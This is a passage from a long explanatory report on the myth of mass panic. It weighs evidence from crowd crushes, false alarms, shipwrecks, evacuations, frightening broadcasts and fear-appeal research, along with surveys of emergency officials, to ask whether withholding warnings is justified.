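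These are net changes in population, so a relative who drives in to help cancels out a resident who drives away. Facebook also blurs the counts between neighbouring squares to protect privacy. Even so, areas that received orders late or at night clearly emptied more slowly and less completely. In part of West Altadena, residents received no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the Eaton fire began. Fifteen of the fire's 17 deaths occurred there. Some people had apparently left on their own after seeing the fire nearby, but departures rose mainly after the order, and most took place in daylight.

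## When do crowds flee, crush or overreact?

Disaster researchers accept that people sometimes panic, and they have tried to work out when. Quarantelli thought panic flight required an unusual combination of beliefs. People must think that a sudden, direct threat to their lives has arisen in a confined space, that they can still get away by their own efforts, and that nobody around them can help. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, a review of the research, adds that the escape routes must seem to be closing fast. People in a sunken submarine or a collapsed coal mine tend not to panic, because they see no way out.

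A fire in a basement club with one narrow staircase could meet all of these conditions. A flood due tomorrow morning meets almost none of them, so the conditions give an emergency manager with a failing dam little reason to withhold a warning. They also support the objection to calling panic a myth. If panic is common anywhere, it should be common in packed rooms, squares and ships, where hundreds of people can die within minutes.

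The supper club and Station nightclub fires nearly met Quarantelli's conditions for panic, but most people in them queued or looked for their friends. The conditions therefore seem to make panic possible but not likely. Crushes, false alarms and shipwrecks are harder tests of this conclusion.

### Why packed crowds are deadly

Crowd accidents happen about once a month somewhere in the world. *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of deaths from 2010 to 2019 at more than 4,500. People can die in a crowd when nobody is fleeing, as the Cincinnati crush showed, so these deaths aren't in themselves evidence of panic.

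People in a loose crowd steer around each other. Above about four or five people per square metre, they get in each other's way and are more likely to stumble. At about seven, the crowd becomes "almost a fluid mass", according to the engineer John Fruin. Everyone is touching several other people, so anyone who moves their feet to keep their balance pushes a neighbour, who pushes the next person. These small pushes can add up and throw people three metres or more. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) notes that accidental contact is hard to tell from deliberate pushing, which may be one reason survivors of a crush blame the people behind them.

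Most victims of crowd crushes suffocate. *High pressures in room evacuation processes* (2017) explains that each time they breathe out, the pressure on their chests restricts the next breath in. Fruin blamed this process for "virtually all crowd deaths", according to *An early warning method for crush* (2010). When people fall, others trip over them and land on top, and those at the bottom of the pile can't breathe.

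The risk of death becomes high above ten people per square metre, but people also die at lower densities, because movement matters too. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* measures the danger by multiplying the density by the variance of people's speeds, which is the square of their standard deviation. A deadly crush at the Hajj pilgrimage on 12 January 2006 began about ten minutes after this product passed 0.02 per second squared. At eight people per square metre, a standard deviation of only five centimetres per second reaches that level, and a guard watching live video could easily miss such small movements. But the flow of people had dropped below a critical level more than half an hour before the accident, so staff who watch for a slowdown may have time to act. These thresholds are rough, since researchers still can't simulate very dense crowds accurately, according to *Exploring Dense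 Crowd Dynamics* (2025).

*Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) uses public videos to reconstruct the 2010 Love Parade crush. The festival ground was apparently not overcrowded, but people arriving and leaving had to share a ramp and a tunnel. Police cordons gave way under the pressure, and the two streams blocked each other on the ramp. Turbulent movement began at about 4:34 p.m., and by 4:48 many people had fallen near a staircase.

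Helbing and Mukerji saw no sudden rush in one direction, so they rejected the idea of a stampede. They accepted that some people must have panicked, and at about 4:55 some tried to crawl over others to escape. But they traced the deaths to the turbulence. In the same crowd, people offered water to those who were screaming and told them they would make it.

Dictionaries define a stampede as a sudden rush, but nobody can rush in a crowd this dense. Feliciani and colleagues therefore think the word fits only accidents in which people run or flee. In 372 news reports of crowd accidents, they found that journalists used "stampede" more often than "panic", although "crush" has become more common in recent years. Readers who are told that a crowd stampeded may blame the people in it, as many did after the Cincinnati concert, and overlook causes such as two streams of visitors having to share one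 ramp.

### Running from false alarms

Crowds do sometimes run. On 24 November 2017, hundreds of people fled along Oxford Street in London from what they thought was a terrorist attack. The cause was apparently a noisy argument between two men at an underground station. The ambulance service treated 16 people and took nine of them to hospital.

In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) searched news reports for false alarms about hostile threats and found 126 over the ten years. In 26 of them, groups of people ran from things like a falling menu board, an overheated laptop and an exploding e-cigarette.

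These flights are a good test of the panic myth because there was no attack to escape, so running brought no safety benefit to offset any injuries it caused. Yet Barr and colleagues found reports of only 19 such injuries, 16 of them on Oxford Street. In 22 of the 26 flights, nobody reported any. People pushed, trampled or otherwise competed in fewer than half of the incidents, and this behaviour appeared more in written reports than in video clips. Many people walked away, stopped to film or went to see what was happening.

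Running also made more sense at the time than it does in hindsight. Since 2015 the British government has advised people to run from a terrorist attack if they can. False alarms peaked in 2017, as did deaths from terrorism in Britain. People mostly ran in stations and shopping centres, which terrorists had attacked or might well attack. A shopper who hears a bang and sees others running has no time to check the cause, and being killed by a gunman she ignored would be far worse than the fall she risks by running from a false alarm.

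Since Barr and colleagues relied on news reports, they probably missed many calm false alarms, and the reports may have left out minor injuries. They also suggest that few people were hurt because most of these flights were small and short. In June 2017 a crowd in Turin fled after mistaking the sound of pepper spray for gunshots, and three people died of their injuries. That flight was large and began in a relatively enclosed square. It is a much better example of mass panic than most of the British cases because the flight from a mistaken threat was itself deadly. The death toll doesn't show whether people also abandoned social rules.

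### Who survives a shipwreck?

Shipwrecks are stronger evidence against the view that people in danger look after one another. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, gathered records of more than 15,000 people in 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011. Excluding the Titanic and the Lusitania, which other researchers had already studied, about 18% of women and 35% of men survived. Crew members were 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. The Titanic, which sank in 1912, was unusual in that 70% of the women and children survived, compared with 20% of the men.

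Women survived at a clearly higher rate than men in only two of the 18 wrecks and at a clearly lower rate in 11. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in such disasters. Women did no better on ships that sank slowly, so a lack of time for chivalry doesn't explain the gap. Their chances relative to men's improved by about ten percentage points when the captain ordered women and children to go first, but only five captains in the sample gave that order. Uppsala University's summary of the research, *Titanic is an Exception among Disasters at Sea* (2012), adds that women survived at a higher rate than men only when threats of violence backed the order.

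But survival rates can't show how people behaved. Men were generally stronger, which helps on a tilting staircase, and in earlier periods they were more likely to be able to swim and wore less restrictive clothing. Elinder and Erixson took these advantages into account but argued that the gap in survival was so large that men must rarely have given way to women. They are probably right, but men could have reached the deck first without pushing women aside. As at the Station nightclub, people in groups were less likely to survive than people who were alone, which suggests that many passengers stayed with their companions.

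Elinder and Erixson also included only wrecks in which at least 5% of the people aboard died, which left out ships that everyone escaped from. Selfishness is also not the same as panic. Seven of the 16 captains whose fate they report did not go down with their ships, and a captain who quietly takes a seat in a lifeboat may be thinking clearly. The shipwrecks are therefore better evidence against universal cooperation than against the claim that panic is rare. They fit Johnson's idea of unregulated competition.

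### Is panic rare only by definition?

Another objection is that researchers have defined panic so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. If panic must be both irrational and antisocial, a researcher can reject any case in which people had a reason to run or stopped to help someone. Almost everybody who runs has some reason. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that rationality is hard to judge in an emergency. Mawson thought cases of panic were hard to identify in practice, whether the term means fear or flight that is inappropriate or only very intense.

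The objection is partly right, because panic is common if it is defined loosely enough. For *The manifestation and causes of public panic*, Wei, Xu and Xu (2024) surveyed people in several Chinese cities in February and March 2020 and reported exceptionally intense panic over Covid-19. Their questions about panic behaviour covered stockpiling masks, buying medicines and isolating at home, so a family that stayed in to avoid infection would count as showing signs of panic.

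One way to test the objection is to count each part of the strict definition separately, recording whether many people ran, whether they pushed others aside, and whether their running hurt anyone. None of this requires judging anyone's reasoning. In the British false alarms, people ran in 26 reported incidents over ten years, competed in fewer than half of those, and caused reported injuries in four. Even running was uncommon, so requiring every part of the definition at once is not the only reason panic is rare.

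"Panic is rare" is a fair summary if panic means crowds fleeing destructively, but not if it includes terror or selfishness. Terror is common in disasters, and the shipwrecks suggest that people often put themselves first when there are too few lifeboats.

### Sensible choices that cause harm together

People who each act carefully can still cause harm together, such as by blocking a road. On 30 March 1979, two days after an accident began at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave and everyone else within ten miles to stay indoors. As many as 140,000 people left over the next few days, according to Dickinson College. Most of this was a shadow evacuation, in which people leave even though no evacuation order or advisory covers them.

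Leaving was a reasonable precaution for a family seven miles from the Three Mile Island plant. They had just heard on the evening news that a meltdown was a remote but real possibility, officials were still drawing up plans to evacuate the area, and a few days with relatives was a small inconvenience. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on an engineering-history website, nevertheless calls these residents "panic-stricken". Most people were able to return by 4 April, and the radiation released had negligible effects on health.

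A shadow evacuation becomes dangerous when people who could stay fill the roads that others need. This happened before Hurricane Rita in September 2005, about three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. According to *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017), nearly 3.7 million people left the Texas coast. Public Health Watch (2026) reported that communities north of Houston began leaving too, and that residents of low-lying Galveston got stuck behind them. Drivers ran out of fuel and water in severe heat, and some began fighting. A bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire.

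Counts of Rita's dead vary. Public Health Watch attributes 107 deaths to the evacuation and six deaths in Texas to the storm, while Baker attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. According to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*, the state linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the storm reached Texas. The Tribune mentions ten heat deaths, but the National Weather Service lists 49 connected with the evacuation. The difference may reflect disagreement about when to blame heat for a frail person's death.

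By any of these counts, dozens of people died in the evacuation. Public Health Watch's figure and Baker's estimate of the number who left give a death rate of about three per 100,000 evacuees. The risk to each person was still small, but it was roughly three times the rate in the 64 earlier evacuations that Quarantelli cited.

Little about the evacuation of the Houston area looks like panic. University of Houston's *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* reports a poll of residents of Harris County and seven neighbouring counties, in which about 70% of those who had left feared wind or flooding from a storm that seemed to be heading almost straight for them. Only one in five gave an evacuation order as their main reason for leaving. *Who Evacuates When Hurricanes Approach?* (Stein, Dueñas‐Osorio and Subramanian, 2010) found that the media and neighbours also influenced people's decisions. Officials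 made the traffic worse by waiting more than a day to open the inbound lanes of two motorways to people driving out.

Evacuation can also kill people when the roads are clear. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. The authorities had ordered them to leave, so public panic doesn't explain these deaths. Many of the patients would probably have been safer staying indoors with their nurses until suitable transport arrived. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths, mostly among old people, to indirect effects of the disaster such as stress and interrupted medical care. That total includes deaths connected with the earthquake and tsunami, so it overstates the number caused by the nuclear evacuation.

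Shops can run out of goods without anyone buying very much. Suppose a supermarket stocks 1,000 packs of toilet paper a week for 1,000 households. If each household buys one extra pack, the shelves will be empty after only 500 have shopped. Anyone who then finds a pack elsewhere has good reason to take two, which can make the shortage worse. Wei and colleagues describe the scarcity of masks and other supplies early in the pandemic as a major source of public anxiety in China.

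Bank runs work much the same way. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so it can't repay them all at once. A customer who hears that others are withdrawing their savings may be wise to join them, even if she thinks the bank is sound. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. Insured customers have much less reason to hurry, because they will get their money back even if the bank fails.

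### Fear of panic and fear of traffic

Officials may describe all of these problems as "panic", but they require different responses. An official who expects mass panic has a reason to tell people less. If she worries about congestion instead, she usually needs to tell them more, including who should leave first and who is safe at home. To keep people from fleeing in the wrong direction, she has to say where the danger is and which way to go.

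Days into Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in August 2017, the city had still not ordered an evacuation (WLRN, 2017). The mayor, Sylvester Turner, argued that putting millions of people on the roads would have been more dangerous. His worry was about traffic, so evidence that people rarely panic does not show whether he was right.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when officials fear a run on a bank or on supplies, because the announcement could start the run. A regulator may reasonably keep quiet for a weekend while arranging to guarantee deposits, and a health ministry may want to secure more masks before advising everyone to wear one. This justifies a delay only while officials are using the time to prepare. The manager of a failing dam has no such reason to wait. If she fears that cars will block the only bridge, she can tell people on the lowest streets to leave first and people on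 the hill to stay at home.

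## What happens when people are told frightening news?

In most of the disasters described so far, people could see smoke or water. An official deciding whether to warn a town worries about what people will do when her warning is their only evidence of danger. Some of the best evidence on this comes from drills and false alarms. Because there is no disaster, any harm comes from the message or the response to it.

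### Five evacuations of one station

The most direct test took place at Monument, an underground station in Newcastle, England. The local transport authority wanted to know whether its communication system would work in an emergency. In *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) described five evacuations of Monument, which they chose because it had the most complex layout on the underground network.

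An alarm bell rang in all five evacuations, but the other information varied. In the first, passengers heard only the bell. In the second, two staff were also there to help. In the third, there were no staff, but passengers heard brief announcements that did not tell them where to go. The fourth had two staff and announcements that gave directions. The fifth had no staff and an improved version of those announcements.

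When only the bell rang, people took more than eight minutes to start moving, and the station was still not clear after 14 minutes and 47 seconds. In the fifth evacuation, announcements told people that a fire was suspected and what to do, and the station was clear in 5 minutes and 45 seconds. Proulx and Sime also gave a time of 10 minutes and 15 seconds for that evacuation, which is still more than four minutes faster than with the bell alone. They judged the fourth and fifth evacuations quick and safe.

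Passengers who heard only a bell, with no explanation, mostly stayed because they had no particular reason to leave. An official who feared panic would have wrongly expected the bell to be the safer warning, and would have expected a stampede if a crowd underground were told there might be a fire.

Each version ran only once, so some of the difference could have come from who happened to be in the station. The improved announcements both named the danger and gave directions, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. These were also drills without smoke, and people might have pushed more in a real fire. Still, the experiment shows that an announcement about a fire need not cause panic by itself.

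### How many people did the Martians frighten?

The most famous case of supposed panic over frightening news involved a radio play. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, in which mock news bulletins described Martians landing in New Jersey and devastating the state. CBS announced four times that it was a drama, but many listeners tuned in late.

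Estimates of the audience for the *War of the Worlds* broadcast differ widely. The C.E. Hooper ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that night and asked what they were listening to. Only 2% gave an answer that indicated the play, and nobody said they were listening to a news broadcast, according to Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow in Slate (2013). If 2% of the country's roughly 130 million people were listening, the audience was about 2.6 million. Reporters at a Long Island newspaper polled 50 people that evening and found four listeners, none of them upset, according to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*.

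The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave much higher numbers in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). According to Origins' *Orson Welles's "War of the Worlds" Radio Broadcast*, he estimated that six million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for real news, and 70% of those, about 1.2 million, were scared. Cantril relied heavily on an opinion poll compiled six weeks after the broadcast. The poll reached homes without telephones, which Hooper had missed, but by then people had read the newspaper stories, and some may have falsely remembered hearing the play. Cantril admitted that the poll gave an audience more than twice as large as any other measure. Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, put the audience higher still, at nine to twelve million, with at least a million people scared into some sort of action.

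Hooper's figure missed homes without telephones, and it would also have missed any family that had already run out of the house. If Hooper was right about the audience and Cantril was right about the proportions, about 740,000 people took the play for news and about half a million were scared. Cantril's larger audience estimate makes the number of frightened people a little over twice as high.

Estimates differ on how many listeners believed the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Cantril's estimates imply 28%, while Quarantelli put the share who even remotely believed it at 12%. On either figure, most of the audience did not believe it.

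More importantly, none of these figures counts people who panicked. In Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell points out that Cantril's 1.2 million were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", and that Cantril didn't define those words. Most radio plays are meant to excite listeners. Cantril's detailed interviews can't show how common panic was either, because he deliberately sought out upset people. Before he started, he knew that 100 of his 135 interviewees had been upset.

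Evidence about what listeners did is patchier. Potter mentions people who loaded their families into cars and drove away. Others looked out of the window, tried another station or checked the radio listings in the newspaper. Quarantelli noted that the stories of flight in Cantril's book came from newspapers, although readers could easily mistake them for survey findings. Cantril's researchers checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found it was false. Six hospitals in New York City had no record of anyone brought in because of the broadcast.

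A few people probably did flee, and hundreds of thousands may have been frightened for a while. The best-documented harm was overloaded telephone lines. New York's police headquarters received an estimated 2,000 calls in fifteen minutes, and the city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that the broadcast had crippled police communications for about three hours. Someone in Trenton with a real emergency could have died as a result. But it is sensible to call the police to ask whether an invasion is real, so these calls were not really panic.

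### A meltdown on Swedish radio

Researchers measured the response to a Swedish broadcast much more carefully. At about 11 a.m. on 13 November 1973, a youth programme on national radio played a fake news report of a meltdown at the Barsebäck nuclear power station in southern Sweden. According to the historian Bennesved's *Katastrofen i Barsebäck och radioaktivitet som informationsproblem 1952–1973*, "reporters" told listeners that radioactive gas was drifting towards Copenhagen and that people there were fleeing to shelters in panic. Actors playing experts implied that escape was useless, because most people had already been exposed without knowing it.

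In fact the plant had not started up and had no radioactive material on site. The programme makers had set the story in 1984 and meant it to introduce a debate about nuclear power. More than a million people had their sets tuned to the channel.

By that evening, other media were reporting panic in southern Sweden. According to some reports, about fifty people were queuing for shelters in Lund. The government's board for psychological defence asked researchers at Lund University, led by the sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren, to find out what had happened. They telephoned a representative sample of 1,089 people and interviewed police and other authorities. Rosengren and his co-workers concluded that there had been no panic flight. According to Quarantelli, fewer than 10% of the audience believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% did anything in response, and nobody fled. Bennesved traces the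 stories about shelters to the fake report itself and says journalists then passed them to one another.

A sample of this size could still miss rare behaviour. If three people in every thousand had fled, a random sample of 1,089 would miss all of them about 4% of the time. So it's very unlikely that more than a few people per thousand fled, but the survey can't rule out fifty people at a shelter in Lund. The police interviews are better evidence on that, because officers would probably have heard about a crowd trying to get into a shelter.

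A bigger limitation is that more than 90% of the audience did not believe the report, so the survey mostly shows that people doubt a frightening broadcast and provides much less evidence about how believers behave. One woman who did believe it told the researchers she had felt as if war had broken out and everyone was going to die. She was thinking of going out to find her husband when he came back unharmed on the tractor. She was terrified, but she wanted to reach her family, as people fleeing real disasters often do.

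### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

People in Hawaii had much better reason to believe the warning they received on 13 January 2018. It was a Wireless Emergency Alert, a US message that goes to all compatible phones in an area without users signing up. It warned of a ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and said this was not a drill. According to the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons*, people would have had perhaps 20 minutes to act before a missile arrived. They learned 38 minutes after the alert that it was a mistake.

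ScienceAlert reported that "mass panic ensued", citing parents who pushed their children down storm drains, people who sat together in bathtubs, and families who called or texted to say goodbye. Most of this was a reasonable response to the alert. It told people indoors to stay well away from windows, and a bathroom is often the best place in a house for that. A storm drain is dangerous for a child, but less dangerous than the open street if a nuclear warhead is about to explode. No one in these examples abandoned or trampled anyone else.

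In other accounts, people often tried to check the warning. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, analysed what people said about their emotions and actions. People looked for more information and other signs of the threat, and watched what those around them were doing. Some became fatalistic. In *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*, Harlow reported for Hawaii Public Radio that a majority of those surveyed had tried to verify the alert through social media, family or friends.

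The Denver families behaved the same way before the flood of 1965, but they had more time. If the missile had been real, someone who spent ten minutes scrolling through social media would have used up half the time available for finding shelter. Some people also had no plan once they believed the alert. The CDC, the US public-health agency, examined social media posts and found that some users didn't know what to do about a nuclear threat. A fuller message and an immediate second source would have helped both groups.

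The alert is a weaker test of whether a warning would clog the roads. People on an island can't escape a missile by driving for 20 minutes, and the alert told drivers to pull over. After a dam warning, people can leave, so the evidence from hurricanes and floods is a better guide to what they would do.

### Does fear make people follow advice?

Health campaigners also argue about frightening messages. Some think fear persuades people to stop smoking or see a doctor, while others think it makes them stop listening. Psychologists have tested this with fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore the advice.

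*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and the other received a less frightening one or none. The researchers then measured people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

To compare such different studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The result, known as *d*, is positive if the more frightening message moved people towards what it recommended and negative if it backfired. The average was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest, but the more frightening messages made people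 more likely to go along with the advice, which is the opposite of what officials fear.

The analysis also found no sign that too much fear drives people away. Highly frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples compared more than two levels of fear. Messages worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit such as regular exercise. Leaving home before a flood is closer to a one-time action.

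Frightening messages were also more effective when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what is recommended or that doing it will protect them. Those without one still helped on average, but less. In a 1966 study by Chu, the effect on behaviour rose from 0.36 when efficacy was low to 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high.

A 1975 study by Fukada, also in the analysis, varied efficacy and the credibility of the source. The messages urged women to get tested for syphilis. The table shows *d* for the more frightening message in four groups of 76 people.

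| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Low efficacy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| High efficacy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

With so few people in each group, −0.19 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between −0.19 and 0.89 is harder to explain that way. If emergency warnings work in the same way, a manager who exaggerates to get people moving may damage the credibility that makes a frightening warning effective. It would also help if she used part of the message to say which road to take and how high to climb. In the Barsebäck programme, experts instead implied that every precaution was useless. Bennesved contrasts it with a 1958 broadcast in which Swedish civil defence staged an atomic attack on Malmö on prime-time television. That programme caused no great controversy, and he notes that civil defence always presented such threats along with reassuring experts and practical advice.

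Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This is true of the averages for the kinds of message, behaviour and audience they examined, but results in single samples varied enormously. Among 52 smokers in a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts, for example, the effect was negative (*d* = −1.57). Small samples produce extreme results in both directions, so this doesn't show that smokers generally react badly, but a campaigner can't assume that every audience will respond like the average one.

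The experiments also differed from real emergencies. The average participant was about 23, and many of the messages were about slow dangers such as smoking and cancer. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether people felt afraid. Nobody had to leave a building or compete for an exit, so the analysis can't show how often a warning would cause a stampede, but it does count against the broader idea that frightened people stop listening to advice. Even so, Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, recommended against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thought teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

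### Distress is a cost too

A frightening message can do harm even if everyone behaves sensibly. UC Irvine (2019) reported that many people in Hawaii remained afraid and anxious for days after learning there was no missile. The study's lead author, Nickolas Jones, said some research suggests such fear may eventually affect health, including through post-traumatic stress disorder. DeYoung and colleagues also found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress, and ScienceAlert mentioned a man who had a heart attack on the beach while he waited for the missile. In 1938 a man in Pennsylvania telegraphed the broadcasting regulator to say that the War of the Worlds broadcast had left his wife and several other women in bed with shock.

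People arguing over whether the public panics can easily overlook the distress that frightening news can cause. Officials should weigh that distress against the lives a warning might save, which is different from assuming that the warning itself will kill people.

The earlier dam example shows how a manager might weigh needless fright against lives saved. The dam had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and a prompt warning saved 50 lives on average. Suppose that 5,000 people live below it. Nine times out of ten, the warning frightens all of them needlessly, an average of 4,500 needless frights, or 90 for each life saved. Most people would probably accept a bad night, and even a few bad days, on those terms. If the chance of failure were one in a million, the same warning would cause about ten million needless frights for each life saved. The manager would then have a good reason not to sound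 the sirens, even if she were certain that nobody would panic.

In the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, DeYoung says that false alarms generally don't create a cry-wolf effect, in which people disregard later warnings. But the people she studied in Hawaii, where there had been a false missile alarm, said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. They also wanted to see a warning confirmed through several channels.

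Officials can reduce distress without hiding the danger. They can tell people what to do, send the same message through several channels and cancel a false alarm quickly. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert in 2018, and a correction after five minutes would have spared people 33 minutes of fearing a nuclear attack.

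## Who believes in mass panic, and why does the belief last?

Frightening news seldom causes mass panic, but officials who expect it may still withhold the news. Quarantelli and Dynes assumed that many officials expected panic. Later surveys of emergency managers found more mixed opinions.

### Five groups in Britain

The most detailed survey is *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013), which covered 448 people in Britain: police officers, civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, stewards at two football clubs, students, and other members of the public. Everyone rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so an average clearly above 4 counts as agreement. The table gives each group's average on three of the topics.

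| Group | People | Crowds panic | Emotion and instinct overcome reason | Officials should restrict information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 115 | 4.07 | 4.58 | 2.76 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 46 | 3.86 | 4.52 | 3.00 |
| Football stewards | 120 | 5.77 | 5.16 | 3.75 |
| General public | 89 | 5.30 | 5.28 | 3.47 |
| Students | 78 | 5.42 | 4.76 | 3.38 |

Police and civilian safety professionals neither accepted nor rejected the general claim that crowds panic, while stewards, students and the public accepted it. All five groups thought that emotion and instinct overcome reason in a crowd, and they all believed in contagion. But the statements about contagion were rather easy to agree with. One was that false rumours spread easily through a crowd in an emergency, which a person can believe without expecting a stampede.

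The same people also held much more favourable views of crowds. Every group agreed that survivors cooperate and sometimes act heroically, and rejected the idea that they wait helplessly for rescue. The police thought both that crowds exaggerate danger and that people don't take it seriously enough. Drury and colleagues think common sense contains both views of crowds. People in Britain have heard of mass panic and of the "Blitz spirit", the solidarity that Londoners supposedly showed under bombing, and they can use either idea to explain an emergency.

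People who believed more strongly in mass panic were more likely to favour restricting information, and this belief accounted for 19% of the variation in support for restriction. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.43, so a person one standard deviation above average in belief was typically 0.43 standard deviations, or about 0.6 of a point, above average in support. Average support across the whole sample was about 3.3, so that person would typically score about 3.9, just short of the scale's midpoint.

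The link is moderate, and all five groups still opposed restricting information on average. The police opposed it most, so officers can evidently think that crowds are emotional and still want to tell them what is happening.

The true link could be stronger or weaker than 0.43. Only two questions measured support for restricting information, and the answers to them correlated only weakly (0.31). A measure this noisy tends to make a link look weaker than it is. But the analysis pooled all five groups, which could make the link look stronger. Stewards believed more in panic than the police did and were less opposed to secrecy, and their lack of training may explain both attitudes.

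Belief in panic also predicted support for leaving the response entirely to experts (a coefficient of 0.36). Belief that social order breaks down predicted support for coercion even more strongly (0.48). But one of the two questions about coercion mentioned "the tendency of crowds to panic", so anyone who doubted that tendency would have had trouble agreeing with the question.

People who had been through an emergency answered no differently from those who hadn't, although only 183 of the 448 reported whether they had. Many of the police and safety professionals received the questionnaire at training events or from colleagues sympathetic to the research. They may know more about crowds than others in their jobs, so the sample may overstate how much their professions know.

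### Italy, the United States, Japan and Israel

Professionals in other countries also believe in panic, and some are less sceptical than the British police. Alexander (2007), in *Misconception as a Barrier to Teaching about Disasters*, gave 19 statements to four groups of students at the University of Massachusetts and three groups of trainee emergency workers in Italy. Belief that panic and looting are widespread was strong. The Italian trainees were more sceptical than the American students, but the difference could reflect nationality or occupation, because all the students were American and all the trainees Italian. An earlier American survey, by Fischer and Drain in 1993, found that local emergency managers in a midwestern state believed that people panic in disasters and that victims are helpless.

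Tatsuya Nogami's *Disaster myths among disaster response professionals and the source of such misconceptions* (2018) compared 401 municipal disaster officials with 600 lay people in Japan. Both groups believed five common disaster myths to some extent. The officials believed in panic slightly less than the public did (the correlation between being a professional and doubting the myth was 0.15). Belief in panic seems to be weaker in Japan than in many other countries, while belief in a post-disaster crime wave is common.

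The highest figures come from Israel. In *Unraveling myths*, Alkalai Tavori and Adini (2024) surveyed 516 police officers, firefighters and ambulance workers, and 504 members of the public. Of these, 90.1% of the first responders and 83.7% of the public agreed that panic is a common reaction to disaster, and 62.4% of responders and 58.1% of the public thought that giving out minimal information reduces panic. About 69% of the responders had direct experience of disasters, compared with 16.5% of the public.

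The average gap between Israeli responders and the public was small. Responders' belief that panic is common averaged 4.18 on the five-point scale, and the public's averaged 4.15. The survey took place less than four months after the attacks of 7 October 2023, and Alkalai Tavori and Adini warn that reports and images of those attacks may have influenced the answers.

The questions also differed between countries. One of the British statements described mass panic as "inevitable", while the Israeli one described panic as "common", a much easier claim to accept. Israeli respondents were also told to think of emergencies that leave only limited time to flee, which are closer to the conditions in which Quarantelli thought panic possible. If some respondents took "panic" to mean terror, they were right that it is common. The surveys therefore don't show that Israeli police are far more credulous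 than British police.

Comparisons within one survey are safer because everyone answered the same questions. Professionals believed in panic less than the public did in Britain, slightly less in Japan, and about as much in Israel, so working in emergencies evidently does not eliminate the belief.

### Does the belief change what responders do?

In July 2026, Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini reviewed the research on this question in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*. They screened 859 sources and found 21 that met their criteria, 14 of which discussed panic. Of the 21, thirteen were theoretical or conceptual, six were qualitative studies, one was quantitative and one used mixed methods.

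Only one of the 21, the British survey of 2013, compared people by how strongly they believed in mass panic. It used a questionnaire to measure which policies they favoured, and did not measure what they did in an emergency. The review found no study that linked responders' beliefs to their conduct in the field.

Alkalai Tavori and colleagues nevertheless concluded that myths have a significant influence on decisions, but their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. They included only sources that discussed how myths influence responders, so the 14 sources on panic can't be counted as independent findings that the influence exists. They also excluded whole books, as well as studies of politicians and senior administrators who were not directly involved in the response. Those officials are often the ones who decide whether to publish an alarming forecast.

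A correlation like the British one also cannot show whether the belief in panic or the preference for secrecy came first. Belief in panic may lead an officer to favour secrecy. Alternatively, an officer who likes to keep control may believe in panic because it is convenient, or poor training may have taught him both attitudes. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of emergency managers the evidence on panic, putting all of them through the same simulated dam failure, and comparing how soon each half issues warnings. The review found no study of whether correcting the myths changes decisions.

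Opinion surveys could also understate the influence of belief in mass panic, because responders follow procedures that other people wrote. Some British stewards and building managers announce a fire in code, for example by calling for "Inspector Sands", so that the public won't understand. Drury and colleagues attribute the practice to concern about mass panic. A steward who would rather tell people plainly may still have to use the code, and a survey would record her as opposing secrecy. For now, evidence that belief in panic delays warnings has to come mainly from records of particular decisions.

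### Why the belief lasts

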